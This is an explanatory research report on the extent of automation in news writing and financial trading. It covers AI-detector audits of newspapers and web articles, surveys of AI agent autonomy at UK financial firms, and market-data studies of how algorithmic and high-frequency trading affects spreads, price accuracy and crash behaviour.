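An audit's results depend partly on which detector it uses. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero, a rival to Pangram, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the first group and 392 of the second. An audit using GPTZero would therefore count as human roughly one in five of the articles that Pangram labels AI-generated.

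### Correcting the shares for detector error

If the error rates are known, it is easy to correct a flagged share. The flagged articles consist of the AI articles that the detector catches and the human articles that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

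The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at large newspapers. If it catches 95% of AI articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share is (1.7 − 1) / (95 − 1), or about 0.7%, and more than half of the flags are mistakes. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of human-written articles, the true share is (1.7 − 0.1) / (95 − 0.1), or about 1.7%.

The last column of the table uses a detection rate of 55%, close to the worst result for rewritten scientific abstracts.

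| Articles | Flagged | 95% detection, 1% false positives | 95% detection, 0.1% false positives | 55% detection, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers above 100,000 circulation | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Papers below 100,000 circulation | 9.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 16.8% |
| Whole sample | 9.1% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 16.4% |

False positives matter most where AI use is rare. They could halve the figure for large papers but take only half a percentage point off the total. Undetected AI use affects the total more, and the total could be as high as 16% if newsrooms use AI mostly for rewriting.

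The assumed false-positive rate of 1% is probably too high for national papers. Pangram flagged only 0.7% of the news articles in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles would have flagged more than that even if none contained AI text. This upper limit on the false-positive rate does not apply to small papers.

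### Why half of new web articles are AI-generated but not half of news

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, gives a much higher figure, estimating that 49.9% of new English-language web articles were AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

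Graphite drew 55,400 articles at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and averaged the results of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. It measured false positives on articles dated before ChatGPT and false negatives on articles it had generated with three recent LLMs. The average error was below 2% for each detector in both tests. Putting the average error rates into the formula lowers the estimate from 49.9% to about 49.6%, so detector error of that size can't explain the gap between the web and the newspapers.

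Different definitions of an AI article can't explain the gap between Graphite's figure and the newspaper audit's either. Graphite counts an article as AI-generated if most of its text appears to involve AI, while the newspaper audit counts any article labeled mixed. Applying Graphite's rule to the newspapers would probably lower their figure and widen the gap.

The results differ mainly because the two audits sampled different kinds of text. Graphite included any page of at least 100 words that was marked up as an article and that its software classified as an article or a list. This included company blogs, product guides and pages written to attract search traffic. Graphite suggests that firms turned to LLMs for these because human writers cost hundreds of dollars an article. The newspaper audit covered only newspapers. Common Crawl also misses some professional journalism because some paywalled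 sites block it (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

Reports of the finding often blur this difference. UTS (2026), a newsletter from the university's media centre, describes the sample in Graphite's first study as "news articles". That study used a single detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%, and Graphite has since replaced it. UTS also cites Graphite's finding that only 14% of the articles ranking in Google's search results were AI-generated. Machine-written articles may therefore make up half of what is published on the web but a much smaller share of what people read.

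Estimates also depend on the age of the pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The higher figure is closer to what Graphite measured, because the lower one includes pages from long before LLMs.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used pages archived before 2022 to estimate false-positive rates separately for different kinds of page, because the free version of the detector Pangram they used made many more mistakes on some kinds. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages but 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language.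 The errors clustered by website, which suggests that the detector was reacting to standard page layouts. The commercial version flagged two pages in a sample of 20,100 old ones.

Graphite's test had given the commercial Pangram a false-positive rate of 1.8%, far above the two in 20,100 that Visokay and colleagues found. The versions and rules differed, but the way each test dated its articles may also have contributed. Visokay and colleagues used copies made before 2022, which nobody could have altered since. Graphite relied on publication dates, and a site owner can rewrite an old article with an LLM and leave the date unchanged, so some of the articles Graphite counted as false positives may have been machine-written.

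### Other audits of news

*Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, with more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024. These include opinion pieces from 25 American, British and Canadian outlets and a broader sample from local newspapers, radio and television. The study counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it, and it ignored partial use.

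After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles flagged as machine-written rose about tenfold in the opinion sections of local papers, almost ninefold in those of college papers, and less at major outlets. The direction agrees with the 2025 audit. The multiples are less informative, because almost everything flagged before ChatGPT must have been a false positive or template text. If detectors wrongly flag 0.2% of articles and the flagged share rises to 2%, the increase is tenfold. If they wrongly flag 0.5%, the same growth in AI use would raise the flagged share to 2.3%, which is less than a fivefold increase.

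There is little evidence from outside English-speaking countries. Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions To Evidence*, trained a detector on 1,800 articles published in 2021 by three large Turkish news sites, and on ChatGPT rewrites of them. The detector flagged about 2.5% of roughly 3,600 articles from 2023 to 2026. Ozdemir takes this as confirmation that the three outlets have used LLMs since ChatGPT's release.

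Correcting for the detector's errors makes that doubtful. The detector was right on 97.9% of its test articles, with similar results for human and AI text. If it wrongly flags 2.1% of human articles and catches 97.9% of AI ones, a flagged share of 2.5% implies that (2.5 − 2.1) / (97.9 − 2.1), or about 0.4%, of articles are AI-written. The flagged share also showed no upward trend between 2023 and 2026, as one would expect if most of the flags were errors. The outlets may still use AI in ways this detector misses, since it was trained on rewrites from a single LLM.

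Another approach tracks word frequencies across many articles instead of judging each one. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had an LLM complete sentences from news stories and identified the words it used far more often than the journalists had, such as "emphasize" and "additionally" in English. Juzek then compared how common the top 20 words in each language were in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. Their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages and by 15% on average across all 34, while that of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5%. The largest increases were in Romanian (89%) and German (71%).

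This makes it likely that LLMs have influenced news writing well beyond English, but it can't be used to estimate the share of articles affected. A few fully generated articles could produce the same increase as many lightly edited ones, and journalists may also pick up the words from what they read.

### Template stories and publishers' own counts

All these detectors test for the style of language models. People write the sentences in a template, so a detector may well label a template story human-written. But the items Ansari and colleagues flagged included weather forecasts and subscription notices that seemed to come from templates. The 9.1% figure for American newspapers could therefore include some template stories and miss many others.

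Publishers' own figures are a better guide to this older kind of automation. AP began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014, and by early 2015 it was producing about 3,000 a quarter, roughly ten times as many as its reporters had written. The newspaper audit also covered three months. If its sample contained none of these reports, adding each of the 3,000 once would raise the machine-written share from 9.1% to about 10.6%. The share would be higher still if many newspapers carried each report. Trading programs can also read such reports, so errors in them can affect trades as well as mislead readers.

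The New York Times reported in 2019 that roughly a third of what Bloomberg News published used some form of automated technology. This is the highest figure cited here for a major news organisation, but "some form" could cover anything from a complete earnings report to one automated paragraph in a human-written article. In 2018, Reuters introduced Lynx Insight, a tool that searches data for patterns and suggests facts and sentences to reporters. Suggestions that reporters use appear in their own articles, so they would not be included in a count of automated stories.

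These output counts are old, and they come from companies that were promoting their technology. They also can't be added to the detector results, because the detectors already flagged some template stories and some publishers now use LLMs for work they used to do with templates.

### AI-run news sites and a forecast of 90%

Some news sites have no reporters. During the newspaper audit, the researchers came across one by accident, the Argonaut. Pangram labelled its articles entirely AI-generated, and the researchers could not trace its staff. NewsGuard, which looks for such sites, had found 49 by May 2023 and 1,271 by May 2025, partly because it had been searching for longer. Its count also doesn't show what share of news is machine-written, because it doesn't measure how much each site publishes or whether anyone reads it.

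In 2011 Kristian Hammond forecast that computers would write roughly 90% of news within about 15 years. Hammond co-founded Narrative Science, whose software wrote articles from data, and Steven Levy reported his forecast in Wired in 2012. Hammond thought computers would add a vast number of cheap articles on subjects that no newspaper would pay a person to cover, and he did not expect reporters to disappear.

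The 15 years are almost over, and American newspapers are still far below 90%. In the audit, Pangram labelled about 169,000 articles human-written and 17,059 machine-written. A 90% share would require about 1.5 million machine-written articles, nine times the human-written count. Even if Pangram missed nearly half of the AI-written articles, the share would be about 16%.

Hammond's figure could be closer to the truth if news were defined more broadly. Counting every automated earnings summary, local weather report and article on an AI-run site would add mostly machine-written items to the total. Nobody has counted news this broadly. The nearest substitute is Graphite's sample of web articles, in which the machine-written share has stayed near 50% for more than a year.

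## Surveys: how much discretion firms and newsrooms give machines

Trade records can show that a program set the terms of an order, and a detector can suggest that an LLM wrote an article, but neither shows whether a person could have stopped the order or changed the article first. Researchers use surveys to ask firms and newsrooms about this directly.

### AI agents in British finance

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, but only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for four degrees of autonomy.

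| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules (constrained execution) | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone except where certain actions need a person's approval (conditional autonomy) | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement (broad autonomy) | 2% | 2 |

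The categories overlap because one firm may run several kinds of agent. The share of firms using agents for decision support equals the share using agents at all, so firms with more autonomous agents evidently run advisory ones too. The 2% is about two firms, so two more would have doubled it.

No more than 9% of the 105 firms, or about nine, expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The share could be higher among firms that trade, because the sample includes insurers and lenders, some of which may have no trading desk. For example, if only 35 of the firms trade in markets and all nine are among them, about a quarter of the trading firms would expect agents to place trades within a year.

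Firms gave agents more discretion in other work. Some 16% already used them to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone relies on it, but a firm can rarely reverse a trade.

### Controls, and knowledge of bought-in systems

Almost all the firms in the full survey (94%) said they had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leakage. A firm can write its policy and run many of its tests before launch, but monitoring and reviews matter afterwards, when the data, the market or the model may have changed. Without them, a firm could easily miss the gradual drift that ESMA warns about.

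Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of AI systems developed in-house, but only 24% said so of systems from outside suppliers. For outside systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts.

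Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems reported, but 53% of those that firms rated high in materiality (importance to the business), up from 35% in 2024. Firms are less familiar with these systems, and 54% of respondents said that applying their usual rules for model risk to suppliers' models was a difficulty in governing AI. A trader supervising an agent bought from a supplier may be able to switch it off but not to tell whether the latest update has changed how it behaves.

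### Why the 2024 survey is not a baseline

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms, which reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than use cases, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in two years.

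If 50 firms each had 20 AI systems, and 20 of those 1,000 systems were fully autonomous, 2% of the systems would be autonomous. The share of firms with an autonomous system could range from 2%, if one firm owned all 20, to 40%, if 20 firms owned one each.

The two surveys also covered different technology. The 2024 figures included every kind of AI, most commonly gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. A gradient boosting model that blocks suspicious card payments without human approval would count as fully autonomous, but it is not an agent that plans a series of actions.

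Counting use cases also gives large firms more weight. In 2024 the median firm had nine, compared with 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international ones. The overall rise in AI use, from 75% of firms in 2024 to 86% in 2026, is a fairer comparison because both figures count firms, though this gives a small building society the same weight as a global bank. The regulators also caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey differed between the two years.

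### Algorithmic markets with few AI agents

Algorithms do more than half of the share trading in India and on the EU venues that ESMA studied, yet hardly any British firms expect AI agents to place trades. The main reason for the gap is that most trading programs are not AI agents. The figures also cover different countries, and the British one is a share of firms rather than a share of trading.

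An execution algorithm can't choose what to buy. A market maker's program has more freedom over prices, but people still set its task and limits. A firm could therefore truthfully answer that no AI agent trades for it, even if its programs send nearly all its orders.

For the same reason, the low figures for agents are not evidence that people approve most orders. A market-making program with fixed rules may send thousands of quotes without approval, and it need not appear in a survey of agents. Some firms may also have counted ordinary execution algorithms in the 46%, since "actions within predefined rules" describes them well.

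### What investors send through algorithms

Investors report a lower algorithmic share than exchanges do. For *U.S. equity market trends 2025*, Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 253 traders at North American investment institutions in the first half of 2025. The traders said they put nearly 40% of their share trading through algorithms. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) reported a figure of about 35% for Europe, where compliance teams and heads of trading desks were cautious about going much further.

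These surveys leave out market makers and high-frequency firms, which trade almost entirely by program. If investors sent 40% of their orders through algorithms and always traded with automated market makers, programs would account for 70% of trading, counting both sides of each trade. Investors also give some orders to a person at a broker, which is called high-touch trading. If that person uses an algorithm, the investor may not count the order as algorithmic, although the exchange might.

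Some investors also let software choose the algorithm. They use an algo wheel, which distributes orders among brokers' algorithms according to preset rules, though a person can still decide what to buy. In the 2025 surveys, 36% of North American desks used one, as did about 47% of British desks and 40% of those in continental Europe.

Brokers use AI mainly to adjust existing algorithms. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) surveyed American brokers in the second quarter of 2026 and found that 32% used AI to tune algorithms in real time and 29% used it to choose venues. Only 6% used it to select a trading strategy, but another 35% expected to do so soon, so that share could rise quickly.

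Investment firms' own trading desks show a similar pattern. InvestmentNews' *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders* describes another Crisil Coalition Greenwich survey, in which 15% of North American traders at these firms already used in-house AI when executing trades and a further 25% planned to start within a year.

The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers around the world in February and March 2026 about AI's role in investment decisions. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, mostly for research, handling unstructured data and generating signals. Only 5%, or about seven managers, used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on investment recommendations or trades. Because that figure covers both recommendations and trades, the number letting AI decide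 on trades could be smaller.

Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) presents this as humans still making the decisions. But the obstacles that managers named suggest this could change. Some 69% cited the quality or availability of data and 59% cited regulation or compliance, neither of which is an objection in principle to machines making the decisions. Over the following year, 91% of managers planned to use more AI.

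### Traders' views of agents in late 2026

Traders expect to keep their jobs for some time because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026). They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others in the industry share it. Participants in an industry discussion summarised in WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* considered fully autonomous agents "nowhere near production-ready" because of risk, governance and security. The headline finding of *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) is similar, although nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in production.

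JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. They do use AI agents earlier in the investment process. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use*, from October, describes investment teams at Citadel that have built AI versions of themselves to do independent research. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which study companies rather than price patterns, to use AI to challenge their ideas rather than to form the investment case.

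This separation depends on the people who make the final decision still thinking for themselves. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees come to rely too heavily on AI output. If an agent has picked the companies, gathered the evidence and written the summary, a manager who accepts its recommendation has formally made the decision but may have contributed little to it.

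Some managers who employ traders see more room to replace them. In Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles*, senior figures at DekaBank and BNP Paribas Asset Management name hedging, the management of risk positions and bond trading as suitable for automation. One executive wonders whether a firm would rather have ten traders, or eight agents with an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise them. Under the second arrangement, two people would oversee trading instead of ten, and only one of them would be a risk specialist.

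### AI agents that make payments

An AI agent can also choose a product and pay for it with a consumer's money. The consumer may approve each payment, which keeps a human in the loop, or set a budget and let the agent choose within it. As with trades, no more than 9% of firms in the British survey expected to use agents to start payments within a year. That figure could understate how often consumers will encounter such agents, because a technology company outside the survey may supply the agent while the bank only carries out the payment. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July, also treats autonomy as a spectrum. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that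 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen if many agents responded to similar information, and warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity as their use spreads across payments, trading and investment.

### Newsroom labels and policies

All these surveys cover finance, and their categories do not transfer directly to news. An editor who says "we use AI" could mean software that suggests a headline, software that drafts an article for an editor, a template program that publishes earnings reports under fixed rules, or an agent that picks a subject and publishes on its own. A comparable survey of editors would have to distinguish between these uses.

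Labels on articles are a narrower kind of self-report. The business site Disrupts rated its article *From trading terminal to AI agent*, about who is responsible when an agent trades, at level 2 of 5 for AI use. According to the label, an AI assistant drafted the text from material an editor had chosen. The site's editorial director, whom the label names, then checked the facts, edited the article and signed it off.

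The site places the article near the bottom of its scale, even though a machine drafted all of it. That makes sense if the scale measures discretion, because a person chose the sources and approved the result. A fund manager uses an execution algorithm in a similar way. A count of machine-written articles and a survey of machine discretion could therefore both be right and still give very different figures for the same newsroom.

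Russell and colleagues found public AI policies at only 7% of the newspapers they checked, while 94% of British financial firms reported having a policy. The gap is partly because the researchers looked for policies that outsiders could read, whereas the financial firms could count internal documents. The newspapers were also not typical, because the researchers chose them for having published an article that the detector had flagged.

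Neither the label nor the policy count shows how often newsrooms publish text that nobody has reviewed. Even where a public policy requires review, an editor short of time may skip it. Journalists' anonymous answers would be better evidence, provided the survey asked about their most recent articles rather than their newsroom's rules.

### Undisclosed use and nominal approval

Nearly half of the firms that responded to the British survey did not complete it. Those with little AI may have stopped because the questions about agents did not apply to them, which would make the 80% figure too high for the industry. Firms with many systems may also have given up because the form took too long, which would bias the figure downward. Every firm was also describing its controls to the authorities that supervise it, which gave it a reason to present them well.

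Even a candid respondent may not know about all the AI used in the firm. An analyst can use a public chatbot without telling anyone, or a supplier can add AI to software the firm already uses. In the 2024 survey, firms listed these embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over three years. Newspapers have the same difficulty. The audits of published text found far more AI use than the articles disclosed.

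Surveys are weakest on what happens when a person is asked to approve something. A firm with conditional autonomy can state which actions need approval, but not how much thought each one gets. It could truthfully report that a human approves every order whether one trader had to approve the 500 child orders from the earlier example or 5,000. In a trading day of eight and a half hours, the trader would have about a minute for each order in the first case and six seconds in the second.

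Records of the approvals would be more informative, especially how long each one took and how often the trader rejected or changed an order. A low rejection rate may mean that the trader isn't checking carefully, or that the program produces few bad orders. To tell which, a firm could put faulty orders in a test system and count how many the trader catches.

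## Market data studies: what algorithmic trading does to prices and liquidity

Trading programs change the prices at which other investors can buy and sell. Researchers have studied their effects on trading costs, price accuracy and market behaviour under stress, which are easy to confuse. Trading costs depend mainly on the spread, the gap between the best price for a buyer and the best price for a seller. Price accuracy is how well prices reflect what people know about a share's value. Behaviour under stress is whether anyone still offers to buy when prices fall fast.

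### Why cause is hard to establish

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) uses the number of electronic messages sent to the New York Stock Exchange, adjusted for trading volume, to track the growth of algorithmic trading. At the start of 2001, the exchange received about 35 messages a minute for each large company's shares. By the end of 2005 it received about 250, and spreads had fallen sharply.

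Algorithms are also used more in markets where trading is already cheap, so the two trends don't show that algorithms cut costs. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) found that high-frequency firms accounted for about 42% of trading in large stocks but only 18% in small ones, using Nasdaq data for 2008 and 2009. Large stocks would have had narrower spreads even without those firms. If fast traders are most active when prices jump, and spreads widen at the same time, comparing calm and volatile days will have the opposite problem and make high-frequency trading look harmful even if it isn't.

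Hendershott and colleagues found that, within a given stock, more algorithmic trading was associated with narrower spreads, but with wider ones once they removed changes common to the whole market. Because the direction of the relationship depended on the method, they looked for an event that had increased algorithmic trading in some stocks before others.

### Automated quoting and the cost of a trade

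Until 2003, clerks for the NYSE's specialists, its appointed market makers, typed in the best prices by hand. The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that updated the displayed price whenever the order book changed. This gave algorithms much faster feedback. The exchange moved six stocks to autoquote on 29 January 2003, more than 200 over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May.

Hendershott and colleagues studied 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003, comparing those that had switched with those that had not. Message traffic rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of stocks. The effective half-spread is the difference between the price of a trade and the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Among the largest companies, it fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which saves an investor $1.70 on a $100,000 purchase. The reduction was about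 5% of the 2001–2005 average for large stocks, which was 3.67 basis points.

Market makers lose money when they trade at an out-of-date price with someone better informed. These losses fell after the switch, probably because algorithms could cancel old quotes in time. Market makers kept part of the gain, since their revenue per trade rose. The researchers suggest they could do this because few firms had good algorithms at first, so competition was weak.

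Traders also offered fewer shares at the best price, which matters to anyone with a large order. The researchers estimated that an increase in algorithmic trading that narrowed the quoted spread by 10% reduced the amount on offer by about 4%. Most large buyers would still pay less overall.

The staggered start makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it has limits. The study found no clear effect in smaller companies, but most of them switched on the last day, which left little to compare. The method is also valid only if autoquote affected spreads solely through algorithms, and faster updates may have helped human traders too or narrowed the displayed spread directly. The final version, *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, appeared in the Journal of Finance in 2011, eight years after the event, and the algorithms it covers are now more than twenty years old.

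### Speed races in London

Suppose a market maker offers shares at £10.00, and news from another market makes them worth £10.01. Several fast firms try to buy at £10.00 while the market maker tries to cancel the offer. One message arrives first and the others fail. Ordinary market data show only the successful message, so researchers can't see that there was a race.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also uses failed messages, which the FCA used its legal powers to get from the London Stock Exchange. The data cover about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest British listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

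The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a reaction to the first. They calculated this limit from the exchange's processing time and the fastest reaction they observed, and capped it at 500 microseconds (millionths of a second).

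The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first successful message beat the first failed one by an average of 79 microseconds. These races took up about 0.0001% of the trading day but accounted for 22% of trading by value. Six firms won 82% of the races. The same six did about 80% of the buying and selling at out-of-date prices, but supplied only 42% of the quotes that were traded against.

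The average race was worth about £2. Spread over all trading outside races, the winners' profits came to 0.53 basis points, or about £5,300 on a £100 million purchase by a fund. These profits are losses for market makers, who have to recover them through wider spreads. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. They extrapolate from their data to estimate that races in share markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the time limit. The final version, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2022.

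This finding is consistent with the New York result because the two are based on different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compared more algorithmic trading with less, whereas the 17% comes from comparing today's algorithmic market with one that has different rules. For example, a market could match orders in frequent auctions instead of one at a time, so that being a few microseconds faster no longer matters. Algorithms may have made trading cheaper than it was on the old trading floor, even if it still costs more than necessary. The 17% is a calculation rather than an observed fall in costs.

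Bad weather provides a more direct test. The fastest traders send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain disrupts the signal. Working with Andriy Shkilko, Sokolov (2017) found in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* that liquidity improved and volatility fell during these disruptions. Spreads do not influence the rain, so reverse causation is not a concern. However, the rain removes only the fastest firms' advantage, and other algorithms keep running.

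HFT can therefore raise or lower costs, depending on whether firms supply liquidity by posting offers that others accept or demand it by accepting other traders' offers. Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, estimated both kinds for 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in liquidity-supplying HFT went with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in liquidity-demanding HFT went with 38% higher spreads. These figures are much less secure than the New York ones because the researchers used the previous share price to separate cause from effect, which works only if that price affects spreads through HFT alone. They advise relying on the direction and relative size of the results.

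### The accuracy of prices

A share price can move because people have learned something about the company, or because a large order has briefly pushed it up or down. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan separated these two kinds of price movement using trades in 120 stocks on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had identified 26 high-frequency firms, leaving out large banks that also trade for clients.

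Their model splits the observed price *p* at each second *t* into two parts:

*p*(t) = *m*(t) + *s*(t)

Here *m* is the lasting part of the price, which changes only with new information, and *s* is a temporary error that fades. In large stocks, each $10,000 of unexpected net buying by high-frequency firms was associated with a rise of 0.21 basis points in *m*, about a fifth of a cent on a $100 share. The firms also tended to trade against the temporary error, which pushes the price back toward *m*. Both results also held on the most volatile days.

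This supports the view that HFT makes prices more accurate, but only over very short periods. The firms' trades predicted price changes no more than three or four seconds ahead, and about half of any temporary error disappeared within a second. The more accurate price helps someone whose order executes in that second, but hardly matters to an investor who holds the share for ten years. The firms also profited at the expense of slower traders, who sold to them just before prices rose. As the researchers point out, nobody knows how other traders would have behaved without HFT.

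*Price Discovery without Trading* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2019) found that most information now enters prices through limit orders, which wait in the order book at a stated price, and that high-frequency firms submit most of these orders. A talk abstract from Imperial College London puts the firms' share of this process at 60% to 80%. If slower traders would have posted the same prices a moment later, that share overstates what the market would lose without these firms.

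Algorithmic trading can also make prices less informative over weeks, even as it makes them more accurate over seconds. An investor who studies a company before it reports earnings profits only by buying before the price rises. If fast programs detect the buying and join in, the price rises too soon and the research is less profitable. Weller (2018) found that prices reflected less of the news before an announcement where there was more algorithmic trading.

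Ibikunle and colleagues trace this to HFT that demands liquidity. A typical increase in this kind of trading was associated with 18% less information in prices before the announcement, while the same increase in liquidity-supplying HFT was associated with 9% more. The finding has the same weakness as their results on spreads.

### When prices fall fast

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, examined the 40 largest stocks in the same Nasdaq data. They divided 2008 and 2009 into ten-second intervals and selected the most extreme 0.1% of price moves, after adjusting for market-wide moves. The 45,200 selected rises and falls had an average size of 0.48%. About two-thirds happened between September and November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis.

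In the average event, high-frequency firms traded a net 243 shares against the price move, so on balance they steadied the price. But Sokolov, a co-author who included the study in the same thesis, shows that this average combines two opposite patterns. When a single stock moved, the firms traded a net 1,296 shares against the move. When two or more stocks moved in the same ten seconds, which accounted for 57% of events, they traded a net 549 shares in each stock with the move, adding to the pressure on prices.

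The likely reason is that a market maker that buys one falling share can expect the rest of its portfolio to hold up, but if ten shares fall together, it may lose on all of them. The researchers estimated that if prices moved sharply against the firms, they could lose $936 in the next ten seconds when one stock was moving and more than $5,000 when more than ten were. The estimate covers only the sample stocks on one exchange, so the firms' actual risk was probably much larger. Losses in many stocks at once would trigger the firms' own limits on total positions.

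The study found little evidence that high-frequency firms cause extreme price moves. In the ten seconds before such a move, the firms traded against it. Even when several stocks had extreme moves at once, the firms demanded less liquidity than their usual response to price changes would predict.

The result is less favourable over shorter intervals. In *HFTs and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency firms made extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds significantly worse, while other traders helped prices recover. Both findings could be right, because a firm that sells during the first second of a crash and buys back over the next nine could appear as a net buyer in a ten-second total.

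### Paying market makers to stay

High-frequency firms on Nasdaq had no duty to steady prices. An exchange could pay market makers to keep quoting, but evidence from Paris suggests that the usual contracts don't solve the problem. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) covers 37 large French stocks in 2013. The designated market makers had agreed to quote prices for most of the day in return for lower fees and small payments for supplying liquidity.

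The researchers looked for steady slides rather than the largest ten-second moves. In a steady slide, the price kept falling unusually fast compared with its recent volatility. They found 148 slides, with an average fall of 1.35%. A typical slide lasted nine and a half minutes. None set off the exchange's safeguards against large price moves.

When only one or a few stocks fell, the designated market makers bought. On two days when 13 or 14 stocks fell together, the market makers sold and slower traders bought. Prices also overshot more on those two days. The later rebound was about half as large as the lasting fall, compared with about a third in the other events.

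The contract partly explains this. It required market makers to show prices on both sides 95% of the time, but those prices could be far from the market. Market makers had to offer the best price for only a small part of the month, so a firm could step back during a crash and still meet its target. The contract also offered no extra reward for staying in the market during a crisis.

The result for broad falls comes from only two days, so the 27 slides on those days are not independent tests. Government austerity measures were also announced on one of the days. But the pattern matches the Nasdaq finding, which is based on thousands of joint events in a different country and a different method.

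During the coronavirus crisis of 2020, spreads widened sharply, but the link between liquidity-supplying HFT and lower spreads became 28% stronger, according to Ibikunle and colleagues. They conclude that this kind of liquidity held up in a long crisis. But their measure covers whole days, so a firm that stopped quoting for the worst ten minutes of a day could still look like a reliable supplier.

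### Cheaper on average, less dependable in a crash

Average trading costs can fall even as liquidity becomes less dependable, because crashes are rare. Suppose trading costs 4 basis points on 249 days of the year and 20 on the one day when the whole market falls. If automation cuts the ordinary cost to 3 but raises the cost on the bad day to 60, the average cost for a fund that trades the same amount every day falls from about 4.1 to 3.2 basis points. But a fund whose clients all withdraw their money on the bad day pays three times as much as before.

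These numbers are invented, but they show why a study of average spreads can't determine whether a market is stable. A study of average price accuracy can't either, because prices can be closer to their true values in almost every second of the year and still overshoot badly for ten minutes.

On a favourable reading of the evidence, algorithms made ordinary trading cheaper, corrected small pricing errors and absorbed shocks to single stocks. On this view, no private firm can reasonably be expected to keep buying while everything falls, and slower investors can step in, as they did in Paris. On a critical reading, investors have come to depend on firms that supply liquidity when it is easy and compete for it when it is scarce. The old specialists had privileges on the exchange, but they also had duties to keep trading and limits on how much liquidity they could take, whereas high-frequency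 firms have no such duties or limits.

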